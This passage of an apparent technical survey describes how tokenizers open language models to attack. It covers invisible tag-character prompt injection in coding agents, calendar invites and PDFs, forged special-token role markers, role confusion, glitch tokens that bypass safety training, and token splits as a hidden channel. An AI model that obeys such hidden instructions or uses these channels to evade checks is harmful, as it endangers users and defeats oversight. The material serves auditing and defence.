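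An additional control, with the same instruction in visible text in the same place, would narrow this down. If the model follows the visible version and ignores the hidden one, it probably did not receive or could not decode the hidden characters. If it ignores both, it may have decoded the hidden text and declined to act on it, as Claude Opus 5 did. In the teachers' tool, the hidden text is part of the user's own message, which a model is supposed to obey, so an auditor of an agent that reads web pages or e-mails has to hide the test instruction in those instead.

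### How vendors responded to reports

Rehberger demonstrated the problem in several coding agents, which can do more damage than adding a line to an essay. In Amazon Q, an extension for a popular code editor, invisible text in a file could make the assistant run commands on the user's machine, though the Claude model behind it sometimes refused. Rehberger reported this on 5 July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said it was resolved as of 8 August but did not publish a security advisory. AWS now warns on its security blog that language models can read and act on hidden text in tag characters. Sourcegraph also fixed the problem in its coding agent Amp, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.

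Both companies fixed their own applications but not the underlying models. To Rehberger's knowledge, Anthropic did not intend to change how its models treat tag characters, so every developer who builds on them has to handle the problem separately. Developers who build on Google's Gemini have to do the same. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google had known of the problem for over a year without fixing it in the model or the API. As a result, Google's coding agent, Jules, was vulnerable to instructions hidden in a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report.

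Google gave its reasons after a later report from the security company FireTail. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni, the researcher behind the report, describes calendar invitations with hidden text. The calendar showed an ordinary title, but when Gemini read the event to the user, it included false details about the meeting and its organizer. This happened even if the user had not accepted the invitation. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted this as leaving responsibility with the user.

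Google's argument is reasonable for the calendar. An attacker can also show a false organizer in visible text, and in both cases the harm depends on a person believing it. But hidden text makes the deception harder to notice, because users who check the event on screen see nothing wrong. The argument also does not cover coding agents, which can run a command from a GitHub issue without the attacker having to deceive anyone.

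FireTail found that hidden text affected Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Claude. The result for Claude conflicts with Rehberger's demonstrations. A chat product and a coding agent can treat the same characters differently even when they use models from the same family, so testing the application itself is more reliable than relying on the vendor's reputation.

### Tag characters in phishing mail

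*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), a report for Microsoft, describes hidden characters used to evade phishing detection rather than to instruct a model. The company had begun searching e-mails for tag characters to find instructions meant for AI assistants. Its first search rule also flagged harmless messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After the company excluded these, most of the remaining hits came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such text.

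On 9 February 2026, the number of hits rose from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million in one day. The senders were advertising business loans from about 150 domains named with words like "capital" and "boost". In the messages Microsoft examined, they had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would not find it but the recipient would still see it intact. The tag characters did not spell anything.

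During the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million such messages per weekday and almost none at weekends. The volume fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. The wider campaign had started before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

This is a blind spot rather than a hidden channel. Microsoft says the invisible character may also affect machine-learning filters, because the tokenizer may no longer produce the usual tokens for "funding", but its report does not measure this effect. Other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. This shows that the filter as a whole depends little on finding particular words, but not how well the trick works against a filter that does depend on them. ActiveCampaign,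 the marketing platform that the senders misused, says its own moderation systems reached the same verdicts with and without the invisible characters, but gives no figures.

The report also provides some evidence about how often attackers hide instructions in e-mail. A search for such instructions in a very large stream of mail mainly found harmless messages and then a phishing campaign aimed at filters. But the search covered only tag characters, and agents may also find hidden text outside e-mail.

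### Special tokens typed as ordinary text

A tokenizer can also give visible characters a meaning that readers would not expect. A chat application joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents into one sequence, with special tokens as markers between them. Each marker has a reserved token number and a written form that programmers can type in their code. A user or the writer of a web page can type the same characters.

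Willison (2026) relays a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares it to SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and command symbols in the input change what the command does. Similarly, an application may paste a document into a prompt and then tokenize the whole prompt at once. If the document contains the written form of a marker, the tokenizer may return the marker's reserved number, and the model receives what looks like a real change of speaker in the middle of the document.

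Willison shows both possible results with the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens the assistant's turn consists of the word "assistant" with some punctuation around it:

| Setting | Token numbers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Special tokens recognized in the text | 32001 | The start of the assistant's turn |
| Text split into ordinary tokens | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 | Punctuation and two pieces of a word |

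A special token and the same string encoded as ordinary text decode to identical characters, so an auditor has to check the token IDs to distinguish them. For every special token in the vocabulary, the auditor puts its written form in a user message and in a document, runs each through the application's own code, and searches the resulting tokens for reserved IDs that the application did not insert itself. If the provider reveals only token counts, the auditor can still get a clue from whether the string was encoded as one token or, say, six.

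The remedy is to tokenize untrusted text as ordinary characters and let only the application add the reserved numbers. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has had a setting for this, "split_special_tokens", since August 2023. The library also has a function that builds the whole chat prompt. Willison thought this function should handle the problem but wanted confirmation, so the auditor should test it too.

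### Whom the model takes to be speaking

Correct encoding prevents a document from inserting a genuine marker, but the model may still misjudge who wrote the text between the markers. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models infer the speaker largely from how a text sounds, and often give this more weight than the marker.

To measure this, the researchers placed the same passages of neutral web text between the markers for different roles, such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

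The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations in four openly available models. When a user's messages were marked as tool output, the probes still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the messages were user text and at most a 20% probability that they were tool output. The marker affected these probabilities, but far less than the style of the text did.

Role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the injected command the same and varied only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text to 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. Even a plain statement that the command came from the user could shift the model's internal representation of who was speaking.

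This fits the results from the teachers' tool, where a sentence from the student saying that the pasted text was only data usually kept the model from following the hidden instruction. If models accept such statements from anyone, an attacker can use them too. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so nobody outside the companies can use it on closed models. But Ye and colleagues attacked several closed OpenAI models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning, and often succeeded. Across the models tested, rewriting that text in a different style with the same argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%.

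A correct tokenizer setting therefore blocks forged markers but has no effect on ordinary prompt injection, so the application still needs limits on what the model can do after it reads untrusted text.

### Hidden text made of ordinary characters

Formatting can also hide instructions from the reader, for example in white text on a white background, a hidden part of a web page or an invisible text layer in a PDF. The characters are ordinary, so a search for non-rendering characters finds nothing, and the tokenizer returns the same tokens as for visible text. The model does not have to decode anything, so this method can work even on a model that cannot read tag characters.

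To find such text, the auditor has to compare what a page shows with what software extracts from it. Microsoft's mail filter can take a picture of a message and read the visible words with character recognition. An auditor can do the same with a document, then examine any text that appears only in the extraction. This comparison also reveals whole sentences written in tag characters, if the extraction keeps those characters.

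Vendors treat some cases of this kind as security flaws. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reports that a link opening Claude with a prewritten message could carry instructions hidden by invisible HTML tags, the formatting commands of web pages. Anthropic fixed that vulnerability.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried the method on two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, by giving them an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking for a complete answer sheet. The page showed five problems, but the text layer contained a sixth, along with requests to reveal the model's identity, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from a film. Both assistants ignored the odd requests. Both noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the page but solved it anyway.

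Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the results do not give a failure rate. But the choice of test instructions matters, because an auditor who had hidden only the odd requests would have concluded that neither assistant acts on hidden text.

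## Finding and repairing under-trained tokens

Unlike the hidden text in the previous checks, an under-trained token looks like an ordinary string to the reader, but the model receives a vector that got little training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes, with the space before it, as a single token.

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share a tokenizer, by similarity when they noticed some strange tokens close to the centre of the whole set (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*). Their first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), reported that the tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in odd ways. When asked to repeat one, a model might give a different word, evade the request or insult the user.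 By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the models in its developer playground still behaved strangely.

Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* suggested a probable cause. Several of the tokens are names of people who took part in r/counting, a Reddit forum where users count upwards, one number per comment. Some of them had posted tens of thousands of times. If those comments were in the tokenizer's training text, the names would have appeared often enough to get their own vocabulary entries. If OpenAI then filtered out comments with no real text before training the model, the names would have stayed in the vocabulary but almost never appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI has not published the tokenizer's training data, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

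### How a vocabulary gets entries that the model never learns

GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B share a tokenizer built from The Pile, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on that dataset. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Model size does not explain the gap, because Pythia 6.7B, about as large as OLMo and also trained on The Pile, had 14. The three models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment. Models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer show the same pattern. The larger of two GPT-2 models had 67 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J, which was trained on different data, had 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

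Matching data does not prevent every under-trained token, because BPE also keeps intermediate fragments in its vocabulary. The five-rule tokenizer from the beginning needs an entry for "fé", number 259, to build "café". If every "fé" in the model's training text came at the end of "café", the tokenizer would always merge it further, and number 259 would never appear in the model's training input. If a user then typed "fé" alone, the model would receive an untrained vector.

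The GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about Nitrome, a game studio. With a space before the name, the tokenizer produced "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token for "TheNitrome", and the model talked about curry dishes.

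A single file can also put useless entries into a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming code, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to their source. Several long tokens came from one document that repeats Latin filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Others, in Swiss German, came from one file of solutions to a word game. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can contribute to the pair counts, but they did not test this.

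Developers can prevent part of the problem by processing text the same way when they train the tokenizer, train the model and run it. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters look untrained, which suggests that some processing step removed them from the model's training text. Land and Bartolo also recommend searching for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.

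### Sorting, ranking and testing the vocabulary

An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can check the whole vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's procedure. It begins by setting aside two kinds of entry that a normal prompt cannot test:

- Partial UTF-8 sequences contain only some of a character's bytes, so they do not decode to readable text.
- Unreachable tokens do decode to a string, but the tokenizer never returns them for it. To find them, a program decodes each entry, encodes the result again and checks whether the same number comes back.

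Land and Bartolo separately list special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text. These tokens may be absent from ordinary text on purpose, but any that the tokenizer accepts in plain text are still ranked and tested with prompts.

The entries set aside are worth checking separately because they often reveal configuration errors. Over 1,400 emoji that Cohere had manually added to the vocabulary of its Command R models turned out to be unreachable. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte F1, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker. No assigned character contains F1, so testing only assigned characters would miss this error.

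Command R's partial sequences included pieces of the English flag emoji, which contains invisible tag characters. Land and Bartolo traced these pieces to a program that converts flag images in Wikipedia pages into emoji. Tag characters therefore occurred in the data of at least one tokenizer. This makes it more plausible that models saw them in training, as Rehberger guessed, although a flag uses only a few of the tag letters.

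The next step is to rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. A model has a table of input vectors, called the embedding matrix, and a table of output vectors, which it uses to score every vocabulary entry as a possible next token. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both, and their embeddings are called "tied".

With separate tables, the simplest measure is the length of the input vector. Training adjusts an input vector only when its token occurs in the text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step. If a token never occurs, its vector therefore shrinks towards zero, or stays at its small starting value if there is no weight decay.

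With tied embeddings, the auditor uses the direction of the output vector. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next one. A token that is never correct receives only this kind of adjustment, so the vectors of all unused tokens drift in a similar direction. The auditor takes some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholder entries or the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in UTF-8, and averages their output vectors to get a reference vector u. For each token i with output vector E_i, the cosine distance from u is:

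distance_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If u is (3, 4), the vector (6, 8) points in the same direction and has a distance of 0. The vector (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and (4, −3), at a right angle to u, has a distance of 1. The tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

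The last step is to test the top 2% of the ranking by prompting the model. Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts that make the token very easy to produce. One shows about twenty identical examples of a device repeating its input. Another imitates an assistant that quotes a word and then explains what it means, and the third repeats the token many times. A token counts as confirmed if the probability the model gives it stays below 1% in all three.

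To see what the 2% limit misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo. They confirmed 191 as under-trained, of which 175 were among the 993 top candidates, so the ranking found 92% of them while testing only 2% of the tokens. (Their main comparison lists 178 because the count varies from 175 to 179 depending on the measure used for ranking.) OLMo's developers provided counts of how often each token occurred in training, and the measures followed these counts closely, from unseen tokens to the most common ones.

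Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The 2% limit was probably too low for some models. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of 2,966 candidates (83%) were confirmed, so there are probably more under-trained tokens below the cutoff. An auditor of such a model should continue down the ranking until confirmed tokens become rare. The method has been tried only on BPE tokenizers, and Unigram vocabularies may give quite different results because they do not keep merge fragments.

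### When only the API is available

Without the weights, the auditor can't rank tokens but can still test likely ones. If the tokenizer is public, long entries that occur inside even longer entries are good candidates, because they may be leftover fragments. Land and Bartolo found some this way in the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2. They then put the suspicious strings in a short Python list of "passwords" and asked each model to reformat the list without changing any of them. Claude 2.1 altered some strings, while the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokenizer, copied them correctly. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many strings that were also under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with its own faulty entries, including phrases from Chinese lottery advertising.

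The security testing tool garak has a probe with 100 candidate tokens. It works best on models whose tokenizer contains those tokens. A model with a newer vocabulary may split the same strings into normal pieces and pass the probe even if its own vocabulary has other under-trained tokens.

These failures can also show which model a product is built on. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how OpenAI's instruction-following models replied to such tokens similarly to the base models they came from. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that it was derived from a Llama 2 model.

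### Why one vocabulary has 556 faulty tokens or 22,026

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report a much higher share of faulty tokens, 17.17% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B. They count glitch tokens, which are entries that a model handles wrongly for whatever reason. Their test asks the model to repeat a token, to spell it character by character and to give its length, and one wrong answer is enough. Li, Liu and colleagues had introduced this combination of tasks in 2024. Land and Bartolo's result for Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size, shows how much depends on the definition:

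| What counts as faulty | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in all three repetitive prompts (top 2% of the ranking) | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
| Fails to repeat the token exactly | Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | Llama-3.1-8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length | Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

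The spelling and length tests account for almost half of the broad count, but the repetition test alone still flags 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo's test. Land and Bartolo give the model many examples to copy and count a token as normal if the model finds it even slightly likely. Tang and colleagues give a plain instruction and require the model's single answer to match the token byte for byte. They also test vocabulary entries that Land and Bartolo set aside, such as partial UTF-8 sequences.

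The broad test catches failures that have little to do with training frequency. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy" and one of the Llama 2 models repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden". Both words are common and must have occurred often in training. The study also counted GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a glitch, although the model had evidently understood the token.

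The three-task test also finds fewer glitch tokens in larger versions of the same model. It finds 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 28% fewer than in the 8-billion version, which has the same vocabulary. Gemma 4 shows a similar difference between its larger and smaller versions. The broad count thus partly measures how good a model is at copying, spelling and counting. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures must depend on the token. They may, but the letters in a long word are also harder to count than those in a short one, however often the model has seen the word.

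It is equally unclear how often users encounter glitch tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues found that they made up more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chats, which suggests that they aren't rare. But in the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used, only 1.9% of the questions contained any. The two studies used different models and prompts, and many of the newer glitch tokens may belong to languages that don't appear in English benchmarks. An auditor can measure how often they occur in a particular application by counting the flagged tokens in its logs.

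Land and Bartolo's narrow definition is suitable for comparing tokenizers, cleaning up a vocabulary or listing strings that will almost certainly fail. The repetition test suits an application that must copy product names or code identifiers exactly, where any error matters whatever its cause. Spelling and length matter only if the application needs them. An audit report should therefore give the three results separately and name the prompts, because readers cannot compare a single "glitch rate" with anyone else's.

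Li, Liu and colleagues needed over a week to test every token, so they built a faster tool called GlitchHunter. Because glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, it groups tokens with similar vectors, tests a sample from each group and searches further only where it finds failures. This cut the time by about 80%. Up to 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the researchers' definition, but it found only 63% of all glitch tokens on average, so it cannot rule out that a vocabulary contains more.

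### Recent models, and odd replies that are not token faults

Newer models still have such tokens. Among the ten models in *GlitchPatch*, the share of these tokens ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in an older Mistral model. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters. When asked to repeat "Azalera", the model answered "saysay", and it gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3.

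Fan and colleagues also found that the number of glitch tokens in Mistral 7B, measured by their repetition test, fell from 2,539 in version 0.1 to 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the drop to more and broader training data but did not test this. Tang and colleagues used a different prompt and counted 3,058 repetition failures in version 0.2, so figures from separate studies should not be combined into a trend.

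The evidence is much weaker for the latest closed models. *GlitchPatch* cites a forum post about GPT-6 repeating tokens endlessly, which can have many causes. It also cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a post about sending Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and a dash. The model often invents the missing text, such as a user's message or a whole conversation, instead of asking what the user meant. One reader got this result about 70% of the time through Claude's website, while another failed in more than 30 attempts there but succeeded through the API.

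That post contains no evidence of a faulty token. The words are among the most common in English, and variations such as "see the story below" have the same effect and produce a story. Hruss thinks the model treats the message as an unfinished text to continue, as a base model without chat training would. A reader suspected that the model has trouble recognizing roles, which would make the behavior similar to the role confusion described in the previous section.

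An auditor who finds a strange reply can use a few extra prompts to check whether a token is at fault. If it is, the model should also fail to copy that token in other sentences, and a change that splits the string differently, such as an added space, should help. In an example from *GlitchPatch*, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a fort-building game, but when asked about "fort awesome" it correctly described an icon library. If the strange reply persists after rewording and the model can copy every token in the prompt, the cause is something else.

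### Why deleting merge rules backfires

If a model cannot handle a token but can handle its parts, one repair is to stop the tokenizer from building the token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the last merge rule for every glitch token, so that the models received the same text in smaller pieces. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen.

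It also broke 9.73% of the normal tokens in Llama and 6.48% in Qwen. Since normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, the total share of faulty tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen.

Deleting a merge rule can also split longer tokens that are built from the deleted one, as the five-rule tokenizer shows. Suppose that "fé" is a glitch token. Deleting rule 4 (f + é → fé) makes the tokenizer return f and é instead, as intended. But rule 5 uses "fé" to build "café", so that word now splits into ca, f and é. In Qwen's vocabulary, deleting the rule for "rastructure" split the normal token "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed the test on it.

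Deleting the rules for the parts as well did not solve the problem. The share of repaired tokens rose in one model and fell in the other, while the damage to normal tokens grew in both.

### Replacing only the faulty token's number

GlitchPatch, the method the paper is named after, does not change the merge rules. After the tokenizer runs as usual, a small program looks up each token number in a table of replacements. In the example, it would replace 259 with the numbers for f and é wherever "fé" stands alone, and leave 260, the token for "café", unchanged.

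The work lies in building the table. For each glitch token, the program looks for all ways to write the same bytes with normal tokens, including combinations that the merge rules would never produce. It ranks them by how often the model fails on the individual pieces and on neighbouring pairs, and tries the best eight in full prompts. A candidate must pass one test each for repetition, spelling and length. It then gets a score from twelve further prompts:

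score = (repaired prompts / 12) − 2 × (broken prompts / prompts passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)

Suppose the model originally passed six of the twelve prompts. A replacement with three tokens instead of one repairs five of the six failures but breaks one of the six successes. Its score is 5/12 − 2 × 1/6 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.08, which is above the minimum of 0.05. If it broke two prompts, the score would be negative and the program would reject the replacement. The best candidate must also pass four new prompts before it enters the table.

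Across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and lowered their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Splitting a token could make spelling and counting easier even for a normal token, but the repair rate for repetition alone was almost as high, at 82.24%.

The repair rate depends heavily on the choice of pieces. Using the two parts from the last merge repaired only 38 to 44% of the tokens in three of the models, and splitting into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. The method also relies on models handling splits they rarely saw in training. Some tokens have no alternative split, including 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, which are mostly single bytes and other short units.

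No normal token became faulty in any model, because the method leaves text without a listed token unchanged. The replacement could still disturb the words around it, so Tang and colleagues also put repaired tokens into 1,500 sentences and asked three models questions about the other words. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

There is also evidence that the repair helps beyond the test tasks. Over the 32 tokens following a replaced token, the models' loss (the measure of prediction error) was 3.8% lower on average. When glitch tokens appeared in questions about named things, sentences to be copied exactly and program code to be completed, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

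Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the repair's effect, because only 489 of the more than 31,000 test cases contained a token with a replacement. The outcome changed in seven of those cases, improving in five and worsening in two.

Each table works for only one version of one model, so developers have to rebuild it after further training. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The method also changes only the input, so it does not help if the model has trouble producing a token in its own answer. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but whoever uses the method has to control the token numbers the model receives, which customers of a text-only API cannot do.

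### Repairs inside the model

Three other methods change the model's computation. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens by the unusual activations they cause, then pushes those activations back towards normal values. GlitchEdit, from an earlier paper by the GlitchPatch group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), mixes the faulty token's vector with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, less than 0.1% of the model's size, that switches on when the input contains a listed token. *GlitchPatch* compares all four on the same ten models:

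| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 0.024% | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 0.012% | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 0.046% | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0% | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch's figure for response time assumes that one request in ten contains a listed token. For requests that do contain one, response time rose by 0.33 to 0.71% in the three models measured in detail.

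This comparison comes from *GlitchPatch*, which introduced one of the methods, and the rival methods did better in earlier tests. Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner and 50.08% for GlitchProber. The broader definition of a glitch token in *GlitchPatch* does not explain the difference, since both methods score slightly lower still there when only repetition counts. GlitchCleaner may have scored higher in the earlier test partly because Fan and colleagues trained it on the glitch tokens with the same prompt they had used to find them, then checked whether the model now answered correctly. A model can pass such a check by memorizing answers. *GlitchPatch* used different prompts for building the table and for the final test.

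GlitchCleaner also had smaller side effects than GlitchProber in tests by Fan and colleagues. It reduced speed from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second, about 5%, while a simple version of GlitchProber reduced it to 11.8. GlitchCleaner left average scores in mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged. GlitchProber lowered the mathematics average from 31.4 to 25.0, mostly because Yi-6B-Chat fell from 40.7 to 11.2.

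If a developer controls the input pipeline, replacing token numbers is the easiest repair to undo and the least likely to affect other text. If the developer can change the weights but not the pipeline, GlitchEdit is an alternative. A developer who has not yet trained the model can avoid much of this work by matching the tokenizer to the training data.

### Do these tokens cause security harm?

Most of the evidence so far is of models copying text incorrectly, stating wrong facts or producing garbled text. These errors can have serious consequences in a program that acts on names or code, but they don't show that an attacker can use under-trained tokens to make a model do something forbidden.

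Early signs of worse behaviour were anecdotal. Besides the insults that Rumbelow and Watkins received, Li, Liu and colleagues report one abusive reply from text-davinci-003 to a token made of question marks and a hyphen. They also found that answers to glitch tokens were about 199 tokens long, compared with 59 for normal tokens, which raises the cost of running the model.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, makes the strongest case for repairing glitch tokens. It reports that they can bypass safety training with simple methods and also affect commercial models and moderation systems. The repair method GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. The researchers informed nine providers of the problem, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

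The same group's later test in *GlitchPatch* found a much lower starting rate. The researchers inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests on average. The gap between 96% and 23% may come from differences in the tokens, prompts and models used. An attacker would pick the tokens that work best rather than draw them at random.

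The later test did not include the same requests without a glitch token, so it does not show how many the models would have answered anyway. The repairs provide some of the missing evidence. GlitchPatch lowered the unsafe rate to 6.1% without changing the text of the requests, so the token numbers must have contributed to the unsafe answers. It is less clear how, because GlitchEdit repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but reduced unsafe answers further, to 8.8% against 15.6%. A model's ability to repeat, spell and measure a token is therefore a poor guide to the token's effect on safety.

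The reported transfer between models also casts doubt on the mechanism. A string that is one under-trained token in one model may be several normal tokens in a model with a different tokenizer. If it causes unsafe answers there too, under-training can't be the reason in that model, and any strange string might have a similar effect. An auditor can test this by sending each harmful request in four versions: without the string, with the string as one token, with the string split into normal tokens, and with an unrelated odd string of the same length. The harm can be tied to that vocabulary entry only if the single-token version produces unsafe answers more often than each of the other three.

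Special tokens pose a separate risk that does not depend on under-training. The talk *Token Injection* describes prompts made only of special tokens that crashed several widely used programs for running language models. The attacker did not have to log in. The remedy, as with forged role markers, is to encode special tokens in untrusted text as ordinary characters. Replacing vectors or splitting glitch tokens does not prevent these crashes.

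## Checking whether the same text always means the same tokens

GlitchPatch, the repair described in the previous section, gives a model a word in pieces that the tokenizer would never return. The text stays the same and only the token numbers change, and the model usually still interprets the word correctly. In ordinary use, a model can also generate a word in different pieces than the tokenizer would choose. The auditor therefore compares the tokens the model generated with the tokens the tokenizer returns for the same text.

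### Counting the splits of a word

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the set of valid tokenizations of a string x as:

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x }

V* is the set of all finite sequences of entries from the vocabulary V, so T(x) contains the canonical tokenization and all the non-canonical ones. A program can check whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it, encoding the resulting text, and comparing the new token numbers with the original ones.

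A five-letter word has four gaps between its letters. If every run of neighbouring letters in the word is a token, the word can be split or left joined at each gap, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 tokenizations. Someone who could choose freely among them could send one of 16 messages, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits, without changing the visible text.

Real vocabularies lack some of these pieces. A program can count the remaining splits without listing them, by working from left to right and adding up the ways to reach each position. For "café" in the five-rule tokenizer, the count looks like this:

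| Position | Tokens that can end here | Ways to get here |
|---|---|---|
| After c | c | 1 |
| After a | a, ca | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| After f | f, af | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| After byte C3 | C3 | 3 |
| After byte A9 | A9, é, fé, café | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 |

In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), Geh, Zhang and colleagues use a diagram based on the same idea for real tokenizers. With Llama 2's vocabulary, the word "Tokens" with a space before it has 52 tokenizations. Counting the space, it has seven characters, which can be split in at most 64 ways. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. The paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷, so choosing freely among them could carry almost 890 bits, or about 110 letters at eight bits each.

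These figures are upper limits for a sender who picks the token IDs and a receiver who sees them. A receiver who gets only the text learns nothing from the sender's choice, because all the sequences decode to the same string. Encoding that string again always produces the canonical tokenization, so converting the tokens to text and back erases any information the choice carried.

The limit is also much lower if unusual splits must stay as rare as they normally are. Llama 2 assigns 99.6% of the probability to the canonical split of "Tokens". If all 52 splits keep their natural frequencies, the choice can carry only about 0.06 bits each time the word occurs, compared with 5.7 bits for a free choice.

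A service that accepts only text does its own tokenizing, so users cannot choose the splits. But the model may still process non-canonical tokens that it generated. If a developer changes the tokenizer after training, the model may also receive splits that were not in its training data.

### How well models read unusual splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three open chat models the same questions in different splits. One version broke the canonical tokens at random into smaller valid ones, and another used a separate token for every character. The models kept these shares of their normal scores, averaged over 20 benchmarks:

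| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

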